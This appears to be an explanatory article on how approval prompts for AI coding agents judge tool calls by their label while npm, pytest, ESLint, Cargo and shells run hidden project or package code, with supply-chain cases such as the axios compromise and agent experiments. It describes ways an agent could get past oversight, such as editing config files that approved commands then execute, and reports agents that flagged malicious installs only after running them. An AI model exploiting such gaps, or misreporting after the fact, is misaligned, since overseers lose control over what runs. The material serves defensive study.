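# Tool calls by AI agents: what their names say and what they execute

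## What an overseer sees and what the machine runs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by requesting actions and reading the results. A coding agent, the most common sort, reads files, edits them, runs programs and repeats these steps until the job looks finished. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a request to run a named command or function with certain arguments. According to Anthropic's *bash tool* page, the company's model Claude replies with a block that names a command, and the developer's application then runs the command and returns the output.

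A *harness* is the program that runs an agent's tool calls. Anthropic, whose own harness is Claude Code, uses the word for the tools, context management and execution environment that turn a language model into a coding agent. A harness can run a call, refuse it, or show an approval prompt and wait. The *overseer* is whoever answers that prompt, which used to mean a person. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar setup for its agent Codex, where a subagent receives the planned action with some recent context and can approve it.

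An overseer who approves a tool call has to judge its *effect* from its *label*. The label consists of the tool's name, the description and the command text. The effect is what the call changes or reaches, including files written, processes started, network connections made and data sent. In a sample prompt from Anthropic, the title is "Bash command", the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is `npm test`. Bash is a *shell*, a program that reads commands and starts other programs. The agent wrote the description and the command. The user can answer yes, answer no, answer yes and skip further questions about commands that begin the same way, or hand the reviewing over to the classifier.

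### Why permission goes by name

An agent issues so many calls, most of them dull, that a person who must read every one will soon stop reading. To keep everyday low-risk actions frictionless, OpenAI lets common benign commands run without approval, and it blocks particular dangerous ones or holds them for review. A harness also has to decide before a command runs, when the text exists but the effects do not. It can compare text easily, but the only sure way to learn what a program will do is to run it.

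OpenAI's *Rules* page explains that Codex treats a command as a list of words and checks whether the list begins with an approved pattern. When a user adds a command to the allowlist, Codex saves it to a file so that future runs can skip the prompt. Claude Code matches the command text against patterns with wildcards. Both tools split simple chains of commands on one line and check each part, so approving the first part doesn't approve the rest. But Anthropic says that a rule to refuse or question a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For a boundary that does not depend on the text, both companies point to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. OpenAI explains that the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it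 must ask.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, printed the full description of a shell tool that they gave to their models, and it is a good specimen of permission by name. Their harness sorts commands three ways:

- Thirteen commands run without asking anyone. They are the read-only ones: five Git queries such as `git status` and `git diff`, plus `ls`, `pwd`, `rg`, `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `wc` and `file`.
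- Six fail outright because they are destructive or hard to reverse, among them forced recursive deletion, `sudo` and `git push`.
- Everything else goes to the overseer. That includes `npm test`, which the description offers as a typical use of the tool.

The shell tool's description lists its side effects as "anything the command does", with file creation, network calls and package installs as examples. The harness does not track which files a shell command touched, and the model is advised to run `git status` afterwards if it needs to know. This is a weak check because `git status` by default leaves out files that the project has told Git to ignore, and it does not cover files outside the repository or network connections. When the model uses the file-editing tool, the harness shows the user the exact change before it happens and adds the file to a list of changed files. It does neither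 when the model makes the same change through the shell.

This was a lightweight harness for experiments, so its gaps may not be typical in every detail. But products also treat edits and shell commands differently. Claude Code can rewind a session to an earlier state, but Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file. Cost also favors the shell. Fan and colleagues found that models with good shell skills could work effectively with the shell as their only general tool, at substantially lower cost, partly because they packed several operations into one call. Working this way moves file changes from the editing tool, which displays them, to the shell, which does not.

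### One test run, step by step

In this example, the overseer approves the sample prompt. The project is in JavaScript, whose standard package manager is npm, and its tests use Jest, a popular test program. What follows is ordinary and involves no attack.

The harness first starts a shell. Claude Code starts a new process for every command, and Anthropic notes that it also applies the shortcuts, functions and options in the user's shell startup file. Anthropic wrote the harness, but the startup file comes from the user and may include lines that an installer added years ago. The prompt does not show this setup or where it came from.

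The shell then finds a program named `npm`, which npm's maintainers wrote, and runs it. The overseer sees the name, but not which copy on the disk the shell ran or which version it was.

npm then opens `package.json`, the file that describes the project, and looks up the entry "test". npm's official documentation defines `npm test` as running whatever command the project has put there. According to npm's *scripts* page, if the project also defines "pretest" and "posttest" entries, npm runs those before and after. One approved command can therefore run three, all written by the project's authors unless the agent edited `package.json` earlier in the session. If npm is set to ignore scripts, it skips the before and after entries but still runs the test entry. npm prints the line it is about to execute at the top of its output, but by then it is too late for the overseer to refuse.

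npm hands that line to a second shell. In npm's sample project the line is a single word, `jest`, and the second shell has to find a program by that name. It finds one because npm has added a folder inside the project, `node_modules/.bin`, to the places where the shell looks, as the manual page for npm's run command explains. That folder holds programs that came with the project's dependencies. At this point code from a third party is running, and neither its name nor its author appeared in the prompt.

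Jest finds its settings file automatically, and its manual recommends writing the file in JavaScript, TypeScript or JSON. A JSON file is only data, but a JavaScript or TypeScript file is a program that Jest executes to get the settings, which makes it *executable configuration*. The project's developers wrote this file, and it can point to more code. The `globalSetup` option, for example, takes the location of a module that Jest runs once before any test file. The manual's example module stores a reference to a running database server so that a matching module can shut the server down when the tests end. Running the tests may therefore legitimately include running a database.

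Last, Jest splits the work among helper processes, by default one fewer than the number of processor cores, according to an earlier edition of the Jest manual. Each helper loads test files, which load the project's code, which loads its dependencies. In a coding session, the agent may have written some of those tests minutes earlier. Jest can also call the system's `find` program to list files, and the machine has to look up that name too.

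The overseer approved a two-word command, but what ran came from Anthropic, the user, npm's maintainers, the project, Jest's maintainers, perhaps dozens of other package authors, and the agent. Without a sandbox, all of it runs with the access of the user's account, and the harness's file rules do not apply to the programs that the command starts. Anthropic says that a rule against reading a given file binds Claude's own file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognizes in shell text, but not a script that opens the file itself. The rule therefore would not stop a test from reading the file.

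An overseer could have learned some of this in advance. `package.json` and the Jest settings are usually short and take a minute to read, though reading the dependencies isn't feasible. The option to stop asking is a bigger problem. In the sample prompt, it saves a rule that allows `npm test` followed by any text, in future sessions anywhere in that repository. Anthropic offers such an option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. The prompt does show which command text is allowed, but a colleague's next update can change the test entry, the settings file and the packages, and therefore what the same command runs.

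### How a shell turns a name into a program

What a command name runs depends on how the shell looks it up. GNU Project's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution*, part of the Bash manual, describes the search order. If a name contains a slash, Bash treats it as the location of a file. Otherwise Bash looks for a shell function with that name, then a command built into the shell, and then a program file. To find a program file, it searches a list of folders, the *search path*, in order and takes the first match. It also remembers where it found a program so that it doesn't have to search again. If Bash finds no match, it runs a function for unknown commands, if someone has defined one.

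The shell replaces aliases before any of that. An alias is a word that the shell replaces with other text as it reads the line, and GNU Project's *6.6 Aliases* states that the replacement can be any valid shell input. Claude Code loads aliases from the user's startup file and applies them to the agent's commands, even though Bash ignores aliases by default when it isn't running interactively.

So the same text can run different things on different days, for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent:

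- Someone installs a tool, and the installer edits the startup file or adds a folder to the front of the search path.
- The user launches the harness from another terminal. Anthropic advises Python developers to activate their project's environment before they start Claude Code, which means that `python` refers to whatever was active at launch.
- An earlier call has changed the shell's state. With Anthropic's bash tool for developers, one shell process stays alive between calls, and a changed variable is still there for the next one. Claude Code discards such variables after each command. An overseer therefore needs to know which harness is in use before knowing whether yesterday's approval is a precedent.
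- The harness substitutes a program. On macOS and Linux, `find` and `grep` in Claude's shell run embedded copies of two other programs, bfs and ugrep.
- The agent is in a different folder, and `npm test` there belongs to a different project.

Harness makers guard against changes to what a command runs when those changes are visible in the command's text. Claude Code asks for approval when a command sets the search path, even if the rest of the command only reads. Its allow rules also stop matching when a command begins by setting a variable that is not on a short list of safe ones. Rules about text can't catch an edited startup file or an upgraded package, because neither changes the command's text.

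### Four sources of the gap

Most differences between a command's label and its effect come from **code the command loads**. The test run above is one example. Another is an *install script*, code that ships in a package and runs while the package manager installs it. In the axios incident, installing a widely used JavaScript package ran an attacker's code through an install script. The label is accurate but incomplete, so the overseer has to look at the files the command will read.

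Sometimes **a tool's description does not match the tool**. A shell call at least displays the command. Many agents also use tools from an *MCP server*, a program that offers functions to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. For these tools, the overseer may see only a name and a description written by the server's author, and no mechanism ties the description to the code behind it. Fan and colleagues gave the same shell tool two different descriptions for an innocent reason, which was that they wanted the models to use it differently in two experiments. Careless or outdated wording can cause a mismatch as easily as a lie can.

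**A call can be altered on its way to the program**, even when the agent's request is fine and the tool does what its name says. Shells routinely replace a wildcard with the names of the files present, and a file name can happen to look like an option. Anthropic has Claude Code ask before running some otherwise read-only commands for this reason. Software that relays messages between the model and the harness can also change a call, and it then matters whether the overseer saw the call before or after the change.

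A call with **a delayed effect** does only what its label indicates at first, but a later event triggers a further effect. For example, code added to a test file doesn't run until somebody runs the tests. A *hook*, a command that a program runs automatically when a set event occurs, may sit on disk for weeks before it runs. Claude Code asks for approval before the agent changes folder and then uses Git, the standard version-control program, even for a harmless query, because running Git in a new folder can execute that folder's hooks. A complete record of the call that created a hook would show one small file written, and the overseer who approved it would have had no reason to object.

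These categories can overlap. For example, a hook is a delayed effect when someone writes it and loaded code when it runs. Separating them is useful because the overseer has to look in a different place for each: the project's files, the tool's source, the path between the agent and the program, or later calls.

Nearly all of these hidden steps come from ordinary software used as its makers intended. Projects have a "pretest" entry because many of them must compile before they can test, and Jest has a setup module because some tests need a database. An overseer who refused every call with hidden steps would refuse most of the work that people want agents for. But an attacker can use the same mechanisms, often without exploiting a flaw in npm, Jest or the harness, by getting code into one of the places where these programs already look for it, and the approval prompt would still read "Run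 the test suite".

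## Judging an install command

An agent that starts on an unfamiliar project usually begins by installing its dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the project needs. In JavaScript the whole command is often `npm install`, with no package named. An overseer can't tell from this command which packages npm will fetch or whether any of them will run code during installation, as any package could for most of npm's history.

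### What npm does when it installs

npm first works out what to fetch. A project's `package.json` lists its dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, gives examples of the notation: `^1.13.6` accepts anything from 1.13.6 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, while `~1.13.4` stops short of 1.14.0. npm normally takes the newest version that fits from its registry, the public server that holds the packages. It then does the same for that package's own dependencies, and for theirs. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite a 2019 finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

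npm then downloads the packages and unpacks them into the project's `node_modules` folder. Up to this point it has only copied files.

A package can declare install scripts, which are commands for npm to run before, during and after the package's installation. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts by default for every package it fetched, including those that nobody on the project had heard of. Most of the scripts do routine work. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, names packages such as bcrypt, which compile native code (code for one type of machine, typically written in C or C++), and others such as Playwright and Electron, which download a large program.

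If a package contains a `binding.gyp` file, which describes how to compile native code, npm starts the compilation even if the package declares no install script, according to GitHub (2026), npm's owner. Gooding reports that a series of attacks known as "Phantom Gyp" used such a file to run code during installation and got past scanners that looked only for declared scripts. An overseer who checked `package.json` for install scripts would have missed it too.

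### Python: source packages, wheels and startup files

pip, Python's usual installer, behaves differently depending on the form of the package. A source package has to go through a build on the user's machine, and the build runs code that the package's author wrote. With a prebuilt package, which Python developers call a wheel, pip only puts the files in place. It prefers a wheel when one fits the machine. The same `pip install` can therefore run a stranger's code on one computer and merely copy files on another, and the command text is identical.

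Code in copied files can still run later. Whenever Python starts, it normally reads certain small files in its packages folder, mainly to learn where else to look for code, and executes some of their lines. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a library for calling many language models through one interface, abused this mechanism. The malware sent cloud credentials, build-system secrets and keys to the attackers. Bagmar and Saraf put the downloads in this March 2026 incident at over 119,000 in less than three hours.

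A startup file does nothing during the installation that an overseer is judging. It takes effect the next time Python starts, which may be during a call to format a file.

### The axios compromise of 31 March 2026

axios is a library for making web requests. It has over 100 million downloads a week, and Tafani-Dereeper counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's account.

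*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, copies parts of the project's post-mortem, including the maintainer's own account of the break-in. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then held a Teams meeting with what looked like a group of colleagues. During the meeting, a message reported that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer, an experienced developer, judged the missing item by its appearance, took it for part of Teams and installed it. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the machine, and it gave the attacker the npm credentials.

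The timeline below combines that post-mortem with two others. Kurmi (2026) wrote one, *axios Compromised on npm*, for the security company StepSecurity. The other comes from Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers for attacks. The accounts differ by about 15 minutes on when npm removed the axios versions.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes `plain-crypto-js` 4.2.0, a harmless copy of the established library crypto-js |
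| 30 March, 23:59 | Version 4.2.1 of the copy adds a malicious install script |
| 31 March, 00:05 | A security company's automated scanner flags version 4.2.1 as malware |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1, which lists `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency |
| 00:23 | Huntress's first observed infection, 89 seconds after the release |
| 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, for projects on the older version line |
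| About 01:00 | Users report the compromise on GitHub, and the attacker deletes their reports |
| 01:38 | Another axios maintainer moves to mark the versions as deprecated and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both axios versions |
| 03:29 | npm removes `plain-crypto-js` |

The version in the first row contained only a working cryptography library. The attacker published it to give the package eighteen hours of history, because scanners treat a package with no history as suspicious.

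Kurmi compared the 86 files of axios 1.14.1 with those of the previous release and found that only `package.json` had changed. The attacker had added the new dependency there. No axios code used it, but npm would install it and run its script, which detected the operating system, fetched a matching trojan and started it in the background. Kurmi measured contact with the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command, before npm had finished working out the dependencies. If anything went wrong, the script suppressed the error and npm reported a normal installation.

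An overseer who approved `npm install axios` that night saw a correctly spelled name, an official registry and a genuine project with a trusted maintainer. Reading the library's code would not have helped. The registry did show two warning signs. Earlier 1.x releases came from an automated GitHub process and had a cryptographic link to the project's build, but 1.14.1 had no such link. The maintainer's email address had also changed. But people seldom check a release's publishing record before installing it. On the older 0.x line, a missing link would have meant little anyway, because the project still published those versions with an ordinary access token.

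Nobody has published a total of infected machines. Huntress saw at least 135 of its customers' machines contact the attacker's server. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* says axios is present in about 80% of cloud and code environments, and Security Point Break (2026) quotes Wiz researchers saying they observed execution in 3% of affected environments. These figures have different denominators, so they can't be combined. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, 100 million a week would be about 1.8 million in three hours, but many of those would have been of older versions.

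Contact with the server also didn't always give the attacker control. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux trojan sent a list of the user's folders and then crashed in containers, the isolated environments in which many automated builds run, and that the Windows script never called its main routine. Huntress, by contrast, says the trojan surveyed every compromised machine immediately. Both analyses found that the Windows script was set to start at every login, which would have let the attacker deliver a corrected version later.

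OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, was one of the affected organizations. Its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated process for signing its macOS applications, including Codex, downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The process had access to the certificate that identifies an application as OpenAI's. The company concluded from the timing that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or changed its software.

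### Why the folder looked clean afterwards

Finally, the script removed the evidence by deleting itself and replacing the package's `package.json` with a clean copy that mentioned no install script and gave the version as 4.2.0. npm reads the version number from that file, so anyone who used npm to list the installed packages would have seen 4.2.0, the harmless decoy, instead of 4.2.1, the version named in the public warnings. They might well have concluded that the machine was fine.

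An agent asked to check its own work would have run into the same problem. It could have listed the packages, read the files and reported an ordinary cryptography library, and the report would have accurately described what was on the disk at that moment.

Kurmi advised ignoring the version number and looking for the folder. No legitimate version of axios depends on `plain-crypto-js`, so the folder's presence meant that the script had run. Elastic Security Labs adds that the project's lockfile, where npm records the exact version of each package it has chosen, and npm's audit logs still held evidence. The script had not altered either. In several open-source projects, a record of network connections exposed the malware by showing that builds had contacted an address that no earlier run had contacted.

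Judging an install after the fact therefore depends on having a record that the installed code couldn't rewrite. A tidy folder is weak evidence that the install was safe, especially if the only check is whether the folder looks normal now.

### Install-time worms

The axios attacker had to publish each malicious release by hand. Other attackers have automated that step with worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next. Akamai dates the first appearance of Shai-Hulud, the best-known npm worm, to September 2025 and describes a new variant from May 2026. The worm steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of that developer's packages. When other developers install those versions, the worm steals their credentials too.

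A different worm, CanisterWorm, appeared on 20 March 2026. Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, listed 47 affected packages on the day of discovery. ChainDrop followed in August and was much bigger. Muncaster (2026) reported its reach in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and the Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. ChainDrop started from an install script and searched more than 140 file locations for credentials. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected it running in ten environments and found that it persisted through AI coding tools, among others.

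ChainDrop also weakens one of the checks that would have worked against axios. The attackers compromised the automated release process of keyv, the first infected package, and published through it, so the package had the kind of publishing link that the malicious axios lacked. An overseer who had learned from axios to look for that link would have been reassured.

*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, October 2026) describes such attacks as ordinary events. One of its examples, then two weeks old, was credential-stealing malware in version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's npm package, which Socket reported in *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026).

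### Pinning, waiting and turning scripts off

Pinning means fixing the exact version that npm may install. A developer can write a single version into `package.json`, but relying on the lockfile is more common. In an analysis of axios, Socket judged that projects were likely safe if their lockfile already held an earlier version and the install followed it. Socket also found that this did not always hold, particularly with npx, which can download a tool and run it immediately. An overseer should treat an npx call as an installation followed by an execution, even when only the tool's job appears in the command.

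OpenAI's signing process had the same weakness outside a lockfile. The company traced the incident partly to a component that the process referred to by a movable tag, which can be reassigned to different code, instead of by a specific commit, which identifies one fixed state of the code.

Pinning doesn't help with a call that adds or updates a package, since that call brings in a new version. Pinning also preserves old flaws. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents projects that pinned popular Python packages to versions with published vulnerabilities, and the agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Someone has to update the pins from time to time and decide again which release to trust.

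A waiting period gives partial protection. The package manager ignores any version younger than a set age, which gives others time to find problems with it. Tafani-Dereeper recommends the setting and notes that most package managers now support it. OpenAI named the lack of a waiting period as the other cause of its exposure. A one-day wait would have blocked both malicious axios releases, which were available for about three hours. The decoy would have made no difference, because the age limit applies to each version separately.

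The axios timeline suggests that waiting to install new releases can work even if everyone does it, because automated scanners check packages as they arrive and can find malware before anyone installs it. A scanner flagged the malicious dependency about six minutes after publication and sixteen minutes before the first axios release that used it. Waiting mainly allows time for the registry's staff to receive such findings. However, it leaves users exposed when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, and it won't catch malware that stays unnoticed for longer than the wait.

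The third choice is to turn scripts off. npm has long had an option to ignore them. That option would have stopped the axios dropper on 31 March, because the dropper depended entirely on an install script. It also breaks packages that need their scripts, which is one reason many projects don't use it.

Ignoring scripts also left another way for code to run. npm can fetch dependencies directly from Git repositories as well as from the registry, using the Git program on the user's machine. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) disclosed that such a dependency could include npm settings that replaced the program npm ran as Git. Code could then run during the install even with scripts ignored. The option did ignore scripts, as its name indicates, but npm did not classify this code as a script. In February 2026 GitHub added a setting that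 blocks Git dependencies, but left it off by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

### What npm 12 blocks and what it leaves open

npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026 and changed those defaults. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out, npm no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the user has allowed them. The block covers the undeclared native build as well. npm also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and from arbitrary web addresses unless the user permits them.

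pnpm, a rival package manager that uses the same registry, had moved earlier. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, pnpm stopped running dependency scripts by default in January 2025, and since April 2026 its default settings have also held back any release less than 24 hours old. npm 12's new defaults deal with scripts and sources and do not include a wait. Robert counts sixteen years in which npm ran dependency scripts automatically. Whether `install` runs a stranger's code now depends on which package manager the agent calls and on its version, and neither the command text nor the approval prompt need show the version.

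npm 12 skips scripts that haven't been approved, completes the installation and lists the skipped packages at the end. Gooding notes that a stricter setting, mainly for automated builds, produces an error instead. By default, a package that needs to compile native code installs without an error and fails later, when the program tries to load the part that npm never built. An agent may then get an error during a test run, several calls after the install that caused it, and the obvious fix is to approve the script.

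That approval is now the call to examine. npm's documentation describes a command that approves scripts package by package and records the decisions in `package.json`. By default, an approval covers only the version installed at the time, so a hijacked later release doesn't inherit it. One option removes that protection by extending the approval to any future version of the package. Another approves every package with unreviewed scripts at once, even if nobody has looked at the scripts, though it still ties each approval to the installed version by default. A refusal applies to all versions, and a blanket approval doesn't override it. Machine-wide installations have no `package.json`, so the user allows scripts for those in the command or in personal settings.

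The approvals are stored in `package.json`, an ordinary project file, so an agent that can edit that file can add approvals directly. An overseer who checks the approval command but not edits to the file will miss these.

The tool lists the packages that have scripts and the command each script starts. It doesn't show whether the script will use the network, read credentials or write outside its own folder. Gooding reports that a contributor has proposed a review mode that would show these things and whether a script has changed since the last approval. Until something like it exists, the overseer still judges each script by a short line of text, although there are now far fewer lines to read.

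npm 12 also leaves the project's own install scripts alone. As Robert points out, it blocks only those of dependencies. If an agent downloads a stranger's project and runs `npm install` inside it, the scripts in that project's `package.json` run as before.

The largest gap is code that runs when a program uses the package. In September 2026 attackers compromised two packages of MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reports that both delivered programs that stole developers' secrets. Neither needed an install script. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the npm version started its malware when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory, and the Python version started it as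 soon as a program imported the package. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, also emphasizes that the malware ran only when the code was used normally. JFrog also found that the Python packages in a Shai-Hulud campaign contained a downloader that ran on import.

Malware that runs on import is older than npm 12, and ChainDrop still relied on an install script a month after the release, presumably because many machines had an earlier version. It would therefore be too strong to say that npm 12 pushed attackers to this method. But blocking install scripts does change which call an overseer should worry about. With a package like MemTensor's, `npm install` only copies files, and the harm comes when a later call starts the program or runs its tests.

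The delay is still useful because it leaves time to inspect the files, or for someone else to report a problem, before anything runs. Many installations also never lead to an import on the same machine. On a build server that only packages an application, for example, blocking the script may prevent the malicious code from ever running there.

### A check before the command runs

None of these settings deals with an agent that asks for the wrong package or uses the wrong source for the right one. Bagmar and Saraf tested such mistakes in June 2026. They built small Python projects whose setup documentation or configuration would lead an agent to a misspelled package, an untrusted package server or a version with known flaws. Each agent got the same request to set the project up, with no hint about security. The experiment covered twelve scenarios and nine combinations of harness and model.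 The harnesses were Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor.

The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, though some accepted a plausible variant, such as a real name without its hyphen. They were much worse at judging sources. Only one of the nine combinations, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, reliably refused a package from an untrusted server on the same machine. None ever refused a vulnerable version. In one scenario, an error message suggested installing a package that the project didn't list, and every agent declined.

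The harness mattered as much as the model. On the same project, Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local server in 10 of 10 runs through Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 through Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to Claude Code's pause before execution. When the server had a public web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs through Claude Code but in all 10 through Copilot CLI, whose built-in instructions put more weight on security. A model's good result in one harness is therefore poor evidence of how it will do in another.

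Bagmar and Saraf's main argument is that an attack counts as caught only if the agent avoids it or raises the alarm before installing, and they scored their tests that way. In the tests of misspelled names, agents installed the wrong package 91 times and pointed out the problem afterwards in 68 of those runs. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from the untrusted server in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the user asked for a quick security review. An overseer could easily mistake such a late warning for diligence, even though the code would already have run.

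A warning that comes after the install can still be useful if a package is vulnerable, because a vulnerable version usually does no harm until someone exploits it, and the developer can replace it before then. npm checks for known vulnerabilities after it installs packages, but an agent may not pass the warning on to the user. In a test with 20 vulnerable npm packages, Opus 4.8 passed it on every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so once.

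Their remedy is a gate of about 400 lines of Python that works with Claude Code. When the agent requests a `pip install`, the harness hands the command to the gate before any shell sees it. The gate makes seven checks and blocks the command if any of them fails:

- whether the name closely resembles that of a popular package
- whether the package exists in Python's public registry
- whether its first release is less than thirty days old
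- whether the command uses a source outside a short trusted list
- whether a requirements file that the command refers to contains a hidden source or a vulnerable version
- whether the command redirects pip to another configuration file
- whether a public database lists a vulnerability in the requested version, with a fix available

The gate doesn't rewrite the command. It returns its reasons to the agent, which can correct the request or tell the user.

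The gate caught ten of the eleven scenarios it was tried on. It missed the package that the error message suggested, which exists and looks legitimate to a program that has no information about where the suggestion came from. The models had caught that package every time, but they had all missed the vulnerable versions, which the gate caught. On the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, the checks of names and sources raised five false alarms.

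These are good results for a small program, but the test favored it. Bagmar and Saraf built the gate for these scenarios, and they say the score doesn't measure how it would do on others. They also didn't test it against an attacker who knows how it works. The gate checks only pip commands, including those issued through the installer uv, so it misses other ways of installing Python packages.

The gate handles only Python, but an equivalent gate for npm would have let `npm install axios` through during the axios incident. The name and source were correct, the project was years old, and the release was too new for any database to list a vulnerability in it. The malicious package, `plain-crypto-js`, was a dependency of axios and didn't appear in the command. Bagmar and Saraf write that a production version should examine every package an install would bring in. A gate that did this would have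 stopped the install, because `plain-crypto-js` was less than a day old. The false-alarm test left out the age check, so it is unknown how often that check would block harmless new packages.

Even the fuller gate would probably have passed the MemTensor packages, because the attackers put new code into existing projects under their proper names. For a release like that, the overseer needs to know how long the particular version has been public, which a waiting period checks. The thirty-day rule checks only when the project first appeared.

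## Judging a formatting, linting or test command

After installing dependencies, an agent spends much of its time checking its own work. A formatter rewrites source code in a uniform layout, a linter searches code for likely mistakes, and a test runner executes the project's tests and counts the failures. Agents may issue these commands dozens of times in a session, so an overseer has good reason to want to approve them just once. Some of these commands only read and rewrite text, but others start by running programs they find in the project, and an overseer can't tell which kind a command is from its name.

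### Which commands run code from the project

gofmt, the standard formatter for the Go language, only handles text. It reads a source file, works out its structure and prints it again in the standard layout. It has no settings file and no plugins, so unless gofmt itself has a flaw, nothing in a project can make it run anything.

Prettier does the same job for JavaScript and other web languages, but it reads settings from the project. According to Prettier's *Configuration File*, these settings can be plain data in formats such as JSON, YAML or TOML, or they can be a JavaScript or TypeScript file, which Prettier has to execute. Prettier's *Plugins* adds that a project's settings file can make Prettier load plugins, which are programs that add languages or formatting rules. Even a settings file in a plain data format can therefore name a program to run.

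ESLint, the most common JavaScript linter, has moved further in this direction. Its *Configuration Migration Guide* describes the change from an older settings format, which could be JSON or YAML, to a newer one. Every file name that ESLint's *Configuration Files* lists for the newer format is for a JavaScript or TypeScript program. That program usually imports plugins and shared settings from npm packages, which are also code. For every file it checks, ESLint looks for settings in the same folder and then in the folders above. One command over a whole repository can therefore run several settings files, including one in a subfolder that the overseer has never opened.

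pytest, a popular test runner for Python, loads a good deal before it reaches a test. pytest's *Writing plugins* sets out the order. After its own components, pytest loads every plugin that an installed package has registered, and then the project's `conftest.py` files, which hold setup code for the tests in their folder. A package that registers a plugin will thus run in every later pytest session in that environment, unless someone turns automatic loading off.

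Even commands that sound informational can run a project's code. A user's bug report on GitHub (2024) shows pytest 8.3.3 running a `conftest.py` file when the user had asked only for pytest's version number. Listing the tests without running them runs more of the project's code, because pytest finds tests by importing the test files, and importing a Python file executes its top-level statements.

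Some build tools run project code during a build. Cargo, Rust's build tool, looks for a file called `build.rs` in a package by default. Rust's *Build Scripts* explains that Cargo compiles and runs this file before compiling anything else in the package. Build scripts usually generate code or compile a library written in another language. Cargo also runs the build scripts of dependencies, even for `cargo check`, which checks for errors without producing a finished program.

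| Command | Project or package code it runs | Who can write that code | Can the command skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gofmt` | None | Nobody | Nothing to skip |
| `prettier` | Settings file, if it is a program; plugins | Project authors, the agent, plugin authors | Yes, an option ignores settings files |
| `eslint` | Settings file, plugins, shared settings | Project authors, the agent, package authors | Yes, options name another settings file or turn off the search |
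| `pytest` | Registered plugins, `conftest.py`, the tests | Package authors, project authors, the agent | Plugins and `conftest.py` yes, the tests no |
| `cargo build` | Build scripts of the project and its dependencies | Project authors, the agent, package authors | No |
| `go build` | None, by design | Nobody | Nothing to skip |
| `go generate` | Programs named in comments in the source files | Project authors, the agent | In part, an option selects which ones run |
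| `go test` | The tests and all the code they load | Project authors, the agent, package authors | No |

The options in the last column help with a first look at a stranger's project but are awkward for daily work. Without the project's settings, Prettier reformats the code in a style the developers didn't choose. Without `conftest.py`, many test suites fail because their setup is missing.

An overseer also can't rely on the prompt to show every option. pytest's *How to install and use plugins* includes an example in which the project's settings file adds options to each run, including which plugins to load. The agent's command could be just `pytest` and still run with all those options.

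The "who can write" column matters most when an agent may edit files without asking. If the agent can also run `eslint` without asking, it can change the settings file and then have ESLint execute the change. The same is true of Prettier and Cargo. A standing approval for gofmt carries no such risk, as long as the shell finds the real gofmt.

### A formatting package that ran malware

ESLint and Prettier can conflict because some ESLint rules concern layout, which Prettier also controls. The npm package eslint-config-prettier turns those rules off, and according to its README, its settings do nothing else. The package has over 30 million downloads a week, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

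In July 2025 the package's maintainer received an email that appeared to come from npm. Messages in this campaign asked maintainers to verify their email addresses as part of routine account maintenance (The Hacker News, 2026). The email linked to a copy of npm's website at an address one letter away from the real one. An attacker used the resulting access to publish malicious versions of the package on 18 July.

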